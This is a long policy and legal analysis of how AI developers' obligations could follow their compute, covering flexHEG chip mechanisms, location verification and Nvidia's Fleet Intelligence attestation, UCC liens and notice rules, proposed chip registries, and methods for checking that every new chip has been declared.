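A guarantee processor can examine a computation but can't identify who ultimately benefits from it, which matters for duties on a particular developer. If the example developer rents 30,000 flexHEG chips, the chips can verify the size of a training run, but the cloud provider still has to say whose run it is. The hardware also can't determine whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them.

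### Checking a chip before it joins a cluster

Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so checking each chip when it joins a cluster would be useful. Several proposals contain parts of such a check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips. This could show which chips work together and, if regulators authorised it, limit how many can connect. RAND's "fixed set" design would allow fast communication only among a selected group of chips.

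Petrie and colleagues propose letting owners use flexHEG devices to prove how the devices are connected. A data centre operator could show that all the chips it bought for a site are on the same network, so none have gone elsewhere. An owner could also prove that its chips are in small clusters with slow outside connections, and might then avoid more detailed checks.

We can infer an admission rule from these proposals, although their authors don't present it as a way to extend a developer's obligations. It might have four steps:

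1. The new chip sends the cluster a signed statement of its identity, firmware version and current rules.
2. The guarantee processors already in the cluster check the signature and compare the new chip's rules with their own.
3. If everything matches, the devices exchange encryption keys and open a fast connection.
4. If something doesn't match, the connection stays closed until the owner updates the chip.

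The developer would then accept the obligation for a new chip by plugging it in, and no one would need to amend a contract or file a new lien. In the running example, the 10,000 chips that arrive through a merger might have different rules, which the developer would have to update before adding the chips to its main cluster.

This would work less well if developers could train large models without fast connections. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A developer might also train several smaller networks in separate clusters and combine them later, somewhat like the "mixture of experts" approach, in which each network handles some of the inputs. Petrie and colleagues think that shrinking the networks would reduce the combined system's performance, so limits could still work if regulators set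 them lower to account for this method.

### Commitments the owner cannot withdraw

FlexHEG devices could also enforce a binding commitment. The owner chooses a rule for its own chips and an end date, and cannot remove the rule before then. The chips can prove to others that the rule is in place. Two developers could each promise to stay under a training limit without giving an outside authority power over their chips, although the antitrust problems with such promises would remain.

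Each side would probably want the other to go first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the two sides take turns, committing some of their chips each time, and that they renew commitments before the old ones expire. If a developer promised to renew a one-year commitment three months early but didn't, its rival would have three months to respond.

The owner has to put a binding commitment on each new chip, so a commitment on 100,000 chips goes out of date as quickly as a fixed list. The admission rule could help if committed chips would connect only to chips with the same commitment. But the developer could still build a separate, larger cluster from its 150,000 new chips. To cover those chips, the developer would also have to make a contractual promise, or the manufacturer would have to ship them with the commitment already in place.

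#### Who may change the rules

In the simplest arrangement, the chip's owner controls the rules. At the other extreme, Petrie and colleagues imagine an international agreement in which certain states, or a large majority of members, must sign every update. A country that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the mechanism.

When the rules apply to a company, the danger is that they could be waived too easily, as with a contract. Requiring a public institute and a second independent body to sign off on any change with their own signatures would be safer. But Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

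The idea for flexHEG came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, who co-wrote the report. He wanted some rules to restrict all future rules, so that no later update could, for example, make chips report their owners to the authorities. The 2025 report concludes that this is probably infeasible in early versions. Such a restriction would need a precise definition of a forbidden update and a layer of firmware that was correct from the start, since nobody could repair it later.

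### Location checks and attestation in 2026

Location checks are much closer to ordinary use than licensing or flexHEG. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its own key. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore messages a chip and receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km and cannot be in China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s.

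The method is best at confirming which country a chip is in. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A timing error of 0.2 milliseconds changes the result by 30 km. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also have another machine near the server answer for it while the chip was elsewhere. Even a perfect location check doesn't reveal who is using the chip or what for.

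#### What Nvidia ships

Nvidia first described its tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. Customers could use it to monitor temperature, power and faults, and to keep an inventory. Nvidia said that the software could only read data from the chips, and that its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

The tool became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. It runs on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but Nvidia supports attestation only on the last two. For attestation, the chip measures its firmware and configuration and signs the result. An Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not whether the chip took part in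 a large training run.

According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia announced on 30 November that certain cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI will have to use the tool to verify their chips and locations for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the example developer had at the start.

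These providers apparently cannot decline the tool, but Nvidia has not announced a start date or exactly how it will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties. Nvidia has announced no such requirement for customers in the United States, so if the example developer put all its new chips in Texas, it could refuse to install the tool or install it on only some of them.

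CNAS reported in December 2024 that chips from AMD, Intel and others already had many of the necessary features, and that Google used hardware security to check remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres. Some companies also sold licences that let them turn chip features off remotely. These features mostly protect the maker or the customer, and a safety institute would still need the right to see the results of any checks.

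The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips' locations but would not give anyone the power to disable them. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster also says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the current bill's requirements, which the industry's trade association had called untested and potentially unworkable. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

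### How ready each mechanism is

Ansari's April 2026 study rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas without a clear way to build them.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Hardware change | Main weakness |
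|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Near-term using commercial features; requires R&D to resist determined attackers | None on recent Nvidia chips | An attacker may extract the signing key |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | None for the software version on recent chips | Shows where a chip is, but not who uses it |
| Offline licensing | Requires R&D | A secure meter and licence checker on each chip | Whoever issues licences can stop the chips |
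| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | An enclosure and guarantee processor | Nobody has shown that it can withstand a determined physical attack |
| Limits on cluster size | Speculative on the chip; near-term through data centre networks | New controls on the links between chips | Some training methods need little communication |

Some of these ratings need updating. Fleet Intelligence became generally available a month after the study appeared, so basic attestation is now a product. Location checks may be too, but Nvidia hasn't explained its method in enough detail to be sure. Neither is yet secure enough to rely on if the owner has strong reasons to cheat and physical access to the chips.

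Ansari also writes that Nvidia's secure computing features don't yet work across several GPUs, so they couldn't be used to verify a large training run. The source is the flexHEG report of April 2025, which adds that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support multi-GPU use. That generation, Blackwell, is now on sale, so the limitation may be out of date.

The estimate that Petrie's security blocks would add less than 1% to the chip seems right. He proposes 10,000 blocks with about 40,000 transistors each, or 400 million in total, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But even a small circuit can take years to design, test and put into production. flexHEG's designers expect that a high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve.

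### Chips without the mechanism

A guarantee from equipped chips does not cover unequipped ones. Suppose Nvidia puts flexHEG into every chip it sells from the day the example developer's obligation starts, while AMD and Google do not. As in the earlier example, the subsidiary's 20,000 chips come from AMD and the 30,000 rented ones are Google TPUs. After a year, the developer has 100,000 equipped chips and 150,000 unequipped ones. If the unequipped chips were all as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days, and the equipped chips could still prove that they had taken no part in it.

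Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that somebody could get around a mechanism like this by stockpiling ordinary chips while they are still legal or by manufacturing new ones in secret. Like the draft treaty, they propose monitoring chip factories and registering chips and data centres. These measures are essential for an obligation that covers all of a developer's compute, but matter less if the aim is only to verify what happens in one known cluster.

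Owners can add some protection to older chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a custom network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a tamper-proof enclosure. Some existing chips might need only a firmware update. But the owner has to cooperate with either change, so retrofitting loses the main advantage of installation at the factory. A regulator could ban developers from using unequipped chips in large training runs after a set date, but let them keep using the chips for other work.

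Even a chip with a guarantee processor could be defective or deliberately compromised. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a batch contains n compromised devices and inspectors sample a fraction p, the chance that they pick at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each device has a 0.1% chance of being inspected, inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance rises to 95% with 3,000 compromised devices and falls below 10% with 100. Inspecting at this rate protects fairly well against a secret training run, which would need a lot of compromised chips, but poorly against theft of a model, because one compromised device might be enough for that.

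### Surveillance, off switches, security flaws and cost

The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s, is a good precedent for worries about surveillance. It was supposed to improve security but contained a built-in way for officials to read private data. Foreign buyers are suspicious of newer features too. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location tools could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

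The designers reply that verification need reveal very little. A flexHEG device could confirm that it is in a permitted region without giving its exact location, or that a training run stayed under a limit without describing the model. Petrie and colleagues would also publish the designs so that anyone could look for backdoors. But they accept that early versions will probably need occasional physical inspections, which would require a record of who owns each device and where it is. This seems reasonable for companies that spend billions of dollars on chips, but it would be much harder to justify for individuals with one or two graphics cards.

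The power to disable chips is a more serious concern. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported Nvidia's view that its chips should not have to include a kill switch. A government that could disable every exported chip could use that power in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote disablement, since many states would refuse to give one authority such influence over them.

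Petrie and colleagues would limit the power with a "baseline ruleset". If a chip's licence expired, the owner could still use it in small clusters or for work that the authorities had approved in advance. Refusing to renew the licence would then stop large training runs without shutting down a hospital's system. But any loophole in the baseline might be permanent, because the authorities could not reliably force owners to update it. The authorities could also require licences from several governments, which would make training harder to permit, or accept a licence from any one of them, which would make training harder to stop.

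Security flaws are almost certain to appear. Intel's SGX, an earlier technology for protecting data inside a processor, suffered a series of attacks after its release. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. FlexHEG's required updates would help fix flaws, but would also make the update-signing keys a very attractive target. For rival states that don't trust one another, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors from different countries and locking the device if their outputs differ.

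The level of security needed depends on who might cheat. Ansari argues for hardware that reliably shows signs of tampering, since no device can resist every attack. That standard should do much to deter an American developer, which would risk prosecution and losing its suppliers if inspectors found broken seals. A government running a secret military project might accept the risk of discovery, so an international agreement needs stronger hardware.

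The cost ranges from trivial to considerable. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of servers for checking locations might cost less than $1 million over several years. For flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie use as an illustration an overhead of 5% of the chip's cost, or 10% for a design with duplicate parts. On 30,000 chips costing $1 billion, that would be $50 million or $100 million. Developers might accept this expense more readily than slower training. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the guarantee processor would slow the data passing through it. If a developer lost 10% of its training speed, it would need about 11% more chips to compensate.

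## How do lenders, buyers and cloud providers learn that chips are bound?

Lenders usually learn about earlier claims by searching public filings under the borrower's name, which works fairly well for a loan to the developer itself. The same search works badly for the buyer of a used chip, because the relevant filing may be under the name of a company that owned the chip years ago. It is also little help to a cloud provider, since a filing against its customer doesn't cover the provider's own chips. A registry indexed by chip would serve buyers better, but no public one appears to exist for AI chips.

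### Why it matters how somebody finds out

Under UCC section 1-202, a person has notice of a fact if they actually know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from the circumstances. "Knowledge" means only actual knowledge (New York State Senate, *Notice; Knowledge*, 2014). A public record can have a similar effect to notice, because the law often treats people as if they had seen what a search would have shown.

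Suppose the example developer grants a safety institute a lien on its chips, then sells some of them to a cloud company without the institute's permission. Under the Delaware Code's *Perfection and Priority*, the result depends on what the institute filed and what the cloud company knew:

- If the institute has filed, the lien normally continues after the sale, even if the cloud company never searched.
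- If the institute hasn't filed but the cloud company knows about the lien, the lien still continues.
- If the institute hasn't filed and the cloud company doesn't know, the company gets the chips free of the lien once it has paid and taken delivery.

A cloud company might buy chips at a suspiciously low price, or from a seller who refuses to say where they came from. The company may then have reason to know about the lien, but that isn't actual knowledge, so an unfiled lien probably wouldn't bind it. A legislature that created binding duties for chips could be stricter and require buyers to ask questions in these circumstances.

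The rule for lenders is harsher on the institute, because a lender that files first outranks an unfiled lien even if it knew about that lien when it made the loan. One public filing would therefore protect the institute's priority far better than writing to every bank.

A filing doesn't bind everyone. Someone who buys chips from a dealer in the ordinary course of business gets them free of any lien the dealer granted, even if the buyer knows the lien exists. A customer who leases chips in the ordinary course is similarly protected for the length of the lease. A developer selling surplus chips is not usually in the business of selling chips, so its buyers would not get this protection.

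If the institute has a contract but no lien, buyers' actual knowledge matters most, because only a buyer that knew about the promise could be liable for interfering with it. The institute therefore has good reason to tell likely buyers about the duty directly.

### What a public filing shows

The public notice of a lien is called a financing statement. The Delaware Code's *Filing* requires it to name the debtor and the secured party and indicate the collateral. That indication can be as broad as "all assets", although the security agreement has to be more specific. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Uniform Commercial Code* also calls for both parties' addresses, so a searcher at least knows whom to contact.

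The institute files in the state where the developer is registered, wherever the chips are. If a Delaware developer has chips in Texas, Ohio and Oregon, the institute files only in Delaware. A subsidiary may need a filing elsewhere. American law treats a subsidiary from a country without a comparable public filing system as located in the District of Columbia.

This system suits future chips because the institute doesn't have to file again for each delivery. The filing normally lasts five years, and the institute can renew it only in the last six months. If it misses the renewal, the law treats its lien as never perfected against anyone who has bought the chips, or taken a lien on them, for value. Even if a developer only doubled its fleet each year, it would have 32 times as many chips after five years, and the perfection of the institute's lien on all of them would depend on that one renewal.

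A searcher who finds the filing won't learn about the safety duty from it. The notice shows only that somebody may have a security interest, and further inquiry is necessary, according to an official comment in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions*. There may be no lien yet, because a secured party can file before the debtor signs the security agreement. In 1988, a bankruptcy court applying an older version of Article 9 held in *PA Record Outlet, Inc. v. Mellon Bank, N.A* that a reasonable searcher who finds relevant information in a filing should inquire further.

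A searcher may need the developer's help to get details of the debt and the collateral from the secured party. Article 9 has a procedure for requesting them, but only the debtor, here the developer, can use it. Under the Maine Legislature's text, the debtor gets one free response every six months, and the secured party can charge up to $25 for each extra one. A lender can refuse to lend until the developer makes the request, but a company that bought the chips from a dealer has much less influence over the developer.

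The institute could add a sentence to its filing, such as "This lien secures a duty to report large training runs", with a link to the full terms. Anyone who read the filing would then know about the duty, but that knowledge alone would not oblige them to perform it.

### When the developer changes its name

A filing office indexes financing statements by the debtor's name, so a search under a company's new name can miss a statement filed under its old one. The statement must use the company's exact registered name, not a trade name. A statement with a small mistake in the name is legally "seriously misleading" only if a search under the correct name would fail to find it.

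Under Section 9-507, the old filing still covers chips that the developer had before the change or acquires within four months after it. It covers chips acquired later only if the institute amends the filing within those four months. A late amendment would generally protect the lien on those later chips only from the day the institute filed it.

Future chips are the ones most at risk from a missed name change. In the running example, the developer acquires 100,000 new chips in a year through purchases and a merger. Suppose it changes its name on the first day, the chips arrive evenly through the year, and the institute doesn't notice the change. About 67,000 of the chips will arrive more than four months after the change. The lien still attaches to those chips, but other lenders can gain priority over it, and a buyer who doesn't know about it can take the chips free of it. In a bankruptcy,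 the estate could probably cancel the lien on them.

Other events can start similar deadlines.

| Event | How long the old filing protects the lien | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes its registered name | For chips acquired up to four months later | Amend the filing |
| The developer merges into a company with a different name, which takes on the lien | For chips the new company acquires up to four months later | File under the new company's name |
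| The developer moves its legal home to another state | Four months | File in the new state |
| The developer sells chips to a company in another state | One year for those chips | File against the buyer in its state |
| None of these | Five years from filing | Renew in the last six months |

The institute's contract could require the developer to give 30 days' notice before changing its name, legal form or home state. The institute should also check the company register every month, because a developer that is hiding chips may not send the notice.

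### What the buyer of a used chip can miss

Suppose a developer sells chips to a dealer without the institute's permission, and the dealer resells them to a university. The university searches under the dealer's name and finds nothing, because the institute's filing is under the developer's name. That filing can remain effective after both sales.

The rule that protects buyers in the ordinary course doesn't free the university from this lien, because the developer created the lien and the rule covers only those created by the university's own seller, the dealer. To be safe, the university would have to find out who owned the chips before the dealer and search for liens under each owner's current and former names.

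Even the right filing may not show whether the developer ever owned these particular chips. If it covers "all AI chips" and lists no serial numbers, the university would need old invoices, which the dealer may not have. A search can also miss a filing that the filing office indexed incorrectly, and under section 9-517 that filing is still effective.

A bank that lends against the dealer's stock faces the same problem. It can rank behind the institute on these chips because the dealer bought them with a perfected lien already attached, and a search under the dealer's name would not have revealed that lien.

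### Registries that follow the asset

Cars have a better system for this purpose. *Perfecting an Article 9 Security Interest*, from the legal teaching publisher CALI, contrasts name-indexed filings with vehicle titles, which use the vehicle identification number. A lender records its lien on the car's title certificate, so a buyer can check the car without knowing every previous owner. For most cars, an ordinary UCC filing isn't enough to protect the lien. But a bank lending to a dealer against the cars in its stock uses an ordinary filing instead of recording its claim on every title.

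The Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty about claims on valuable mobile equipment, led to an online International Registry for aircraft that opened in 2006. Anyone can search it for an airframe, helicopter or engine by manufacturer, model and serial number. The first registered claim generally ranks first, even if the creditor knew about an earlier unregistered claim. An international registry suits aircraft because they regularly cross borders and change operators, which AI chips increasingly do too.

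The disadvantage is that each aircraft or engine needs its own entry. An airline can promise a lender a claim on every engine it buys, but the registry can't protect the claim on a particular engine until someone identifies that engine and registers the claim. If a developer bought 60,000 more chips, a registry modelled on Cape Town would need 60,000 more entries, whereas an existing UCC filing would already cover them. Software could submit the entries in bulk, but the developer or lender would still have to send the list of chips.

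Congress could create one national registry for AI chips without rewriting every state's version of the UCC. Under Article 9, if a federal statute or treaty sets its own requirements for protecting a lien on certain property, meeting those requirements replaces the state filing. Congress would have to decide whether an entry in the registry gives notice only of liens, or also of duties to report and admit inspectors.

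#### Klerman and Bechtold's proposal

Klerman and Bechtold would use registries to support restrictions on many kinds of movable property. Their models include registries of ships, vehicles and land, and records of patents and other intellectual property. According to Donald Kochan's review for Jotwell, they would combine these with newer tools such as QR codes, radio tags and blockchains. A buyer could scan the tag on a server and see the restrictions on each chip inside it.

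They suggest that a beneficiary should have to register a restriction before enforcing it. It would also have to keep its contact details up to date, so that an owner could ask about the restriction or pay to have it removed. They compare registration and renewal fees to a tax on pollution, because a restriction makes later buyers spend time checking for it, and the fees make its creator take that burden into account.

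*The Cost of Personal Property Servitudes* (Mulligan, 2024) argues that goods are hard to check for restrictions because they are small, mobile and often interchangeable. All three apply to AI chips to some extent. A person can carry one in a suitcase, and one H100 does the same work as any other. If stickers marked the unrestricted chips, a dishonest seller could move one to a restricted chip.

But AI chips are expensive enough to justify better identification than a sticker. The maker could build the identifier into the chip as a cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy than a QR code.

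### Designing a registry for AI chips

Several AI governance proposals, including Belfield's agreement on chip exports, call for a chip registry, mainly so that governments can find the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing chips from production to the companies that use them by combining a global registry with chain-of-custody records, checks on buyers' identities and location checks after sale.

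In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to train one model across many sites.

A registry that also warns lenders and buyers needs to record what duties apply and when they end. It might have these fields:

| Field | Contents | Who enters it | Who can see it |
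|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number and the chip's public key | The maker, before the first sale | Anyone who already has the identifier |
| Holder | The owner, its parent, and any customer with a large reservation | The seller and buyer together, or the provider and customer | The regulator; others can check a name they already have |
| Location | Country and data centre | The holder | The regulator sees the site; anyone with the identifier sees the country |
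| Obligation | The duty in standard wording, and how to contact the beneficiary | The beneficiary, with the holder's consent or legal authority | Anyone with the identifier |
| Date | When the duty starts and expires | The beneficiary | Anyone with the identifier |
| Transfer | Earlier holders and any pending sale | The registry | The regulator, and the parties to a pending sale |
| Release | The beneficiary's signed statement that the duty has ended | The beneficiary | Anyone with the identifier |

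The registry should also keep a record for each company, which would solve much of the problem with separate entries for future chips. If a developer has promised to report training runs on every chip it acquires, its company record would include that promise. When the developer takes ownership of a chip, the registry would automatically copy the promise to the chip's record, but only if somebody reports the purchase.

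Duties that bind only the developer should end when it sells the chip. Others might stay with the chip under a statute or a lien. The record has to distinguish between them, or a university that buys an old chip could wrongly conclude that it has inherited all of the developer's promises.

A sale could then work like this:

1. The seller lists the chips' identifiers and names the buyer.
2. The registry shows the buyer which duties will stay with the chips.
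3. The buyer confirms that it has received the chips, preferably with a signed message from each one.
4. The registry changes the holder, removes the seller's personal duties and adds the buyer's.

The buyer's confirmation matters because a developer could otherwise claim to have sold chips it had secretly kept. Dealers that never switch the chips on could confirm receipt in the ordinary way and leave the next user to send the signed message. The registry should also record lost and destroyed chips, with some evidence, because a developer could falsely claim that a missing batch had been destroyed.

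For the database to bind anyone, a statute would have to provide that a registered duty binds later holders even if they didn't search. It would also have to provide that an unregistered duty doesn't bind a buyer who didn't know about it, which would give beneficiaries a strong reason to register promptly. I would let a buyer rely on an official search result that wrongly shows no duty, because the registry is better able than the buyer to prevent its own mistakes. Under the UCC, by contrast, the searcher bears the risk of an indexing error.

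### Which parts should be public?

There is a reasonable case for publishing the whole registry, since journalists, researchers and rival companies could spot suspicious gaps and the public could see who controls the most compute. But a complete list would also reveal each developer's total holdings, its new orders and the location of its most valuable hardware. Competitors could use the orders to predict one another's plans, and thieves or hostile governments might use the locations to target the hardware.

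A buyer needs little of this information. It already has the chips' identifiers and the seller's name, so the registry can show it the chips' duties and whether the seller is the recorded holder. It doesn't need to see the seller's other 240,000 chips or the price the previous owner paid. A lender needs somewhat more, since it may lend before the chips have identifiers. The developer could authorise the lender to view the company record for a limited time.

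The chip registry should allow searches for particular chips but forbid bulk downloads. It should use long random numbers as search keys, because a competitor could work through ordinary serial numbers in sequence. Existing filing systems are more open. Delaware's Secretary of State, for example, may sell the public bulk copies of all its UCC filings, at least weekly. Those filings contain very little information about the collateral, so bulk copies of them do less harm than bulk copies of a chip registry would.

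Delaware law lets filings for certain financial assets keep details out of the public record by referring to a list that the secured party keeps. The list must contain confidential information or describe at least 100 specific items. This rule doesn't apply to chips, but a chip registry could similarly publish a short description of a duty and keep the sensitive terms with the institute.

The regulator's database would still be a very attractive target for spies. If on-chip location checks showed only the region, the registry would have to store less sensitive information. National inspectors could keep the street addresses, while the shared registry recorded only the country. This would make the registry less useful for planning inspections, but lenders and buyers would lose almost nothing.

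### Giving notice without a search

Some people won't search the registry or won't know that they should. The chip's management software could show them the duties attached to the chip when they install it. Makers already give many chips a certificate that links the device to its cryptographic key. The registry could sign a second certificate that lists the chip's current duties, for the software to display.

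Chip certificates would be particularly useful to cloud customers, who never see a label on a server. A developer renting 30,000 chips could check the certificates remotely before starting a training run. The certificates would need to expire quickly, perhaps after 30 days, so that they did not omit a new duty or include one that had ended. Each chip's private key would also have to stay secure, since someone who extracted it could probably make a restricted chip look unrestricted.

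Lenders, buyers and cloud providers could not use Nvidia's current attestation service to learn that a chip is bound, because its results don't show who has a lien on the chip or what its owner has promised.

Contracts can give notice without any new technology. The developer can promise to tell every buyer about the duty and to make each buyer do the same when it resells the chips. Each buyer that signs has actual knowledge and a contractual duty of its own. But if one careless or dishonest seller leaves out the terms, later buyers are neither told nor bound by contract. If each seller has a 90% chance of passing on the terms, there is only a 73% chance that they reach the third buyer.

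A contract is the most practical way to notify a cloud provider that rents its own chips to the developer, because the provider has little reason to search for liens against a customer that isn't borrowing from it. The developer should therefore disclose its inspection duty before it reserves any capacity. Providers that already ask who owns their customers, as the November 2026 export rule requires some to do, could add a question about compute obligations to the same form.

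Securities filings could also reveal a developer's safety duty. CoreWeave's loan terms, for example, are public because it filed the agreement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. But disclosure rules exist to inform investors, so a company may leave out a duty it considers immaterial to them. It can sometimes redact sensitive terms, and private companies often file nothing. A bank would probably read a borrower's disclosures before lending $1 billion, but the law doesn't generally presume that a buyer of used chips has read the original owner's filings.

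### Following one sale and one loan

Suppose the example developer is a Delaware company and the institute has filed there against "all AI chips". On 1 March, the developer sells 5,000 of its original 100,000 chips to a Texas dealer without the institute's permission. In July, the dealer sells them to a second developer, which is also in Texas and knows nothing about the lien.

The second developer searches in Texas under the dealer's name and finds no filing by the institute. The chips are still subject to the lien, because the Delaware filing protects the lien for a year after the sale to a company in another state. If the institute discovers the sale and files in Texas before the following March, it keeps its claim. Otherwise, the law treats the lien as never perfected against the second developer, which then owns the chips free of it. The second developer could spend eight months training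 models on the chips without knowing that its ownership was in doubt.

Even if the institute files in time, the second developer doesn't have to report its own training runs, because it never promised to. The lien secures the first developer's promise, so the institute could claim the chips if the first developer broke that promise.

With the chip registry, the second developer would look up the 5,000 identifiers before paying. It would see the institute's lien, whether any reporting duty stays with the chips, and whether the institute has released them. If the dealer had never registered its purchase, the registry also would not list the dealer as the holder. The second developer could then ask for a lower price, get a release from the institute, or buy different chips.

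It is easier for a lender to learn that chips are bound, because it deals directly with the developer. Before financing the 30,000 chips that arrive on 1 June, the lender searches Delaware's filings under the developer's registered name and finds the institute's filing. It asks for the agreement and learns about the reporting and inspection duties. The lender can still rank ahead of the institute on these chips if it files in time.

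But if the developer changed its name on 15 January and the institute didn't amend its filing, a search under the new name may not find that filing. The chips also arrive more than four months after the change, so the institute's lien on them is unperfected. This lender would have ranked first anyway if it filed on time. The institute would lose more to a later general lender, which could also rank ahead of it.

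The 30,000 chips may not have identifiers in the chip registry when the lender agrees to the loan, so the lender would check the developer's company record, which stays with the company if it changes its name. When the chips arrived, the registry would add the developer's duties to all 30,000 chip records, and the lender would add its lien. If the lender later seized the chips, bidders could look up which duties stayed with the chips before making an offer, instead of asking an insolvent developer for its old contracts.

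## How can an outsider check that every new chip has been declared?

An outsider can compare the developer's declaration with other companies' records, then check a random sample of the chips in person. This should work well for chips bought recently through ordinary sellers, but it works much less well for older chips and unrecorded sales.

An obligation that automatically covers every new chip still needs this check, because the beneficiary may not know about some of them. If the example developer leaves its subsidiary's 20,000 chips out of its report, the contract still covers them, but the safety institute has no reason to ask about them.

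### Comparing three records

The institute would need three lists for the same date: the makers' deliveries, the data-centre operators' inventories and the developer's declaration. Each should give serial numbers as well as totals. With totals alone, 500 undeclared chips could go unnoticed if the developer still listed 500 scrapped ones.

| Mismatch | What it may suggest | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
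| A maker delivered the chip, but the operator doesn't have it | The chip went to another site | It is in transit, in storage or away for repair |
| The operator has the chip, but no maker lists it | It came through an unrecorded sale | It is a warranty replacement, or the maker's old records are incomplete |
| A maker delivered the chip, but the developer didn't declare it | The developer left it out | It arrived after the reporting date, or the developer returned or resold it |
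| The developer declared the chip, but no maker lists it | The declaration is false | Somebody mistyped the serial number |
| The operator holds the chip for the developer, who didn't declare it | The developer left it out | The operator hasn't updated its customer list |
| The developer declared the chip, but the operator doesn't have it | The chip moved without notice | It failed and the operator removed it |

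The comparison could work like this:

1. The institute starts with the last confirmed stock, adds deliveries, and subtracts returns, resales and scrapped chips.
2. It groups the companies on each list by their ultimate parent.
3. It matches the serial numbers and asks for documents that explain each mismatch.
4. It sends inspectors to sites with unexplained mismatches, and to a random sample of the others.

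Grouping the companies matters because a search of the makers' records under the developer's own name would find at most 90,000 of its 150,000 new chips. The others went to the subsidiary, the cloud provider and the company that later merged into the developer.

Suppose the makers' records show 220,000 chips for the whole group, its data centres hold 217,300, and the developer declares 200,000. Shipping and repair records show that 2,000 chips are in transit and 700 are away for repair, which explains the gap between the first two figures. The institute then finds that all 20,000 undeclared chips went to the subsidiary. The developer may have hidden them, or its staff may have thought the duty to declare excluded subsidiaries. In either case, the institute can send an inspector to the subsidiary.

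Real delivery records are harder to follow. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy through server builders, distributors or many small resellers. The maker's list may therefore end with a company that never uses the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest requiring makers, sellers and resellers to report transfers. Belfield would hold the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, which gives each seller a good reason to record the next buyer.

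The three lists are also not always independent. If the developer runs its own data centre, it writes both the inventory and the declaration. If it rents TPUs from Google, the maker and the operator are the same company, and there may be no sale to record. An inspector's count can replace the missing independent record in both cases.

The institute also needs a right to see the lists. A developer can promise to have its suppliers send the institute copies of their delivery notices, but it will receive them only from suppliers it knows about. A law requiring every maker and seller to report would also cover the suppliers the institute doesn't know about.

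### Sampling chips

If all three lists have serial numbers, a computer can compare every entry. The institute needs sampling for slower work, such as tracing a chip through several resellers and confirming where it is now. As with finding compromised devices, if a fraction u of the delivered chips is undeclared and the institute checks a sample of n, the chance of finding at least one undeclared chip is 1 − (1 − u)^n.

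If 10% of the new chips are undeclared, a random sample of 29 gives the institute about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are undeclared, it needs a sample of about 299 for the same chance. For a large fleet, these sample sizes barely depend on the total number of chips. If the example developer left 10% of its 150,000 new chips undeclared, that would be 15,000 chips, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. A small sample can therefore be enough to find an important omission. Belfield similarly argues that auditors don't need to check every chip, because a frontier training run uses so many.

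The calculation makes three assumptions:

- The delivery records are complete.
- The institute picks the chips at random, after the developer has submitted its declaration.
- The check always recognises an undeclared chip.

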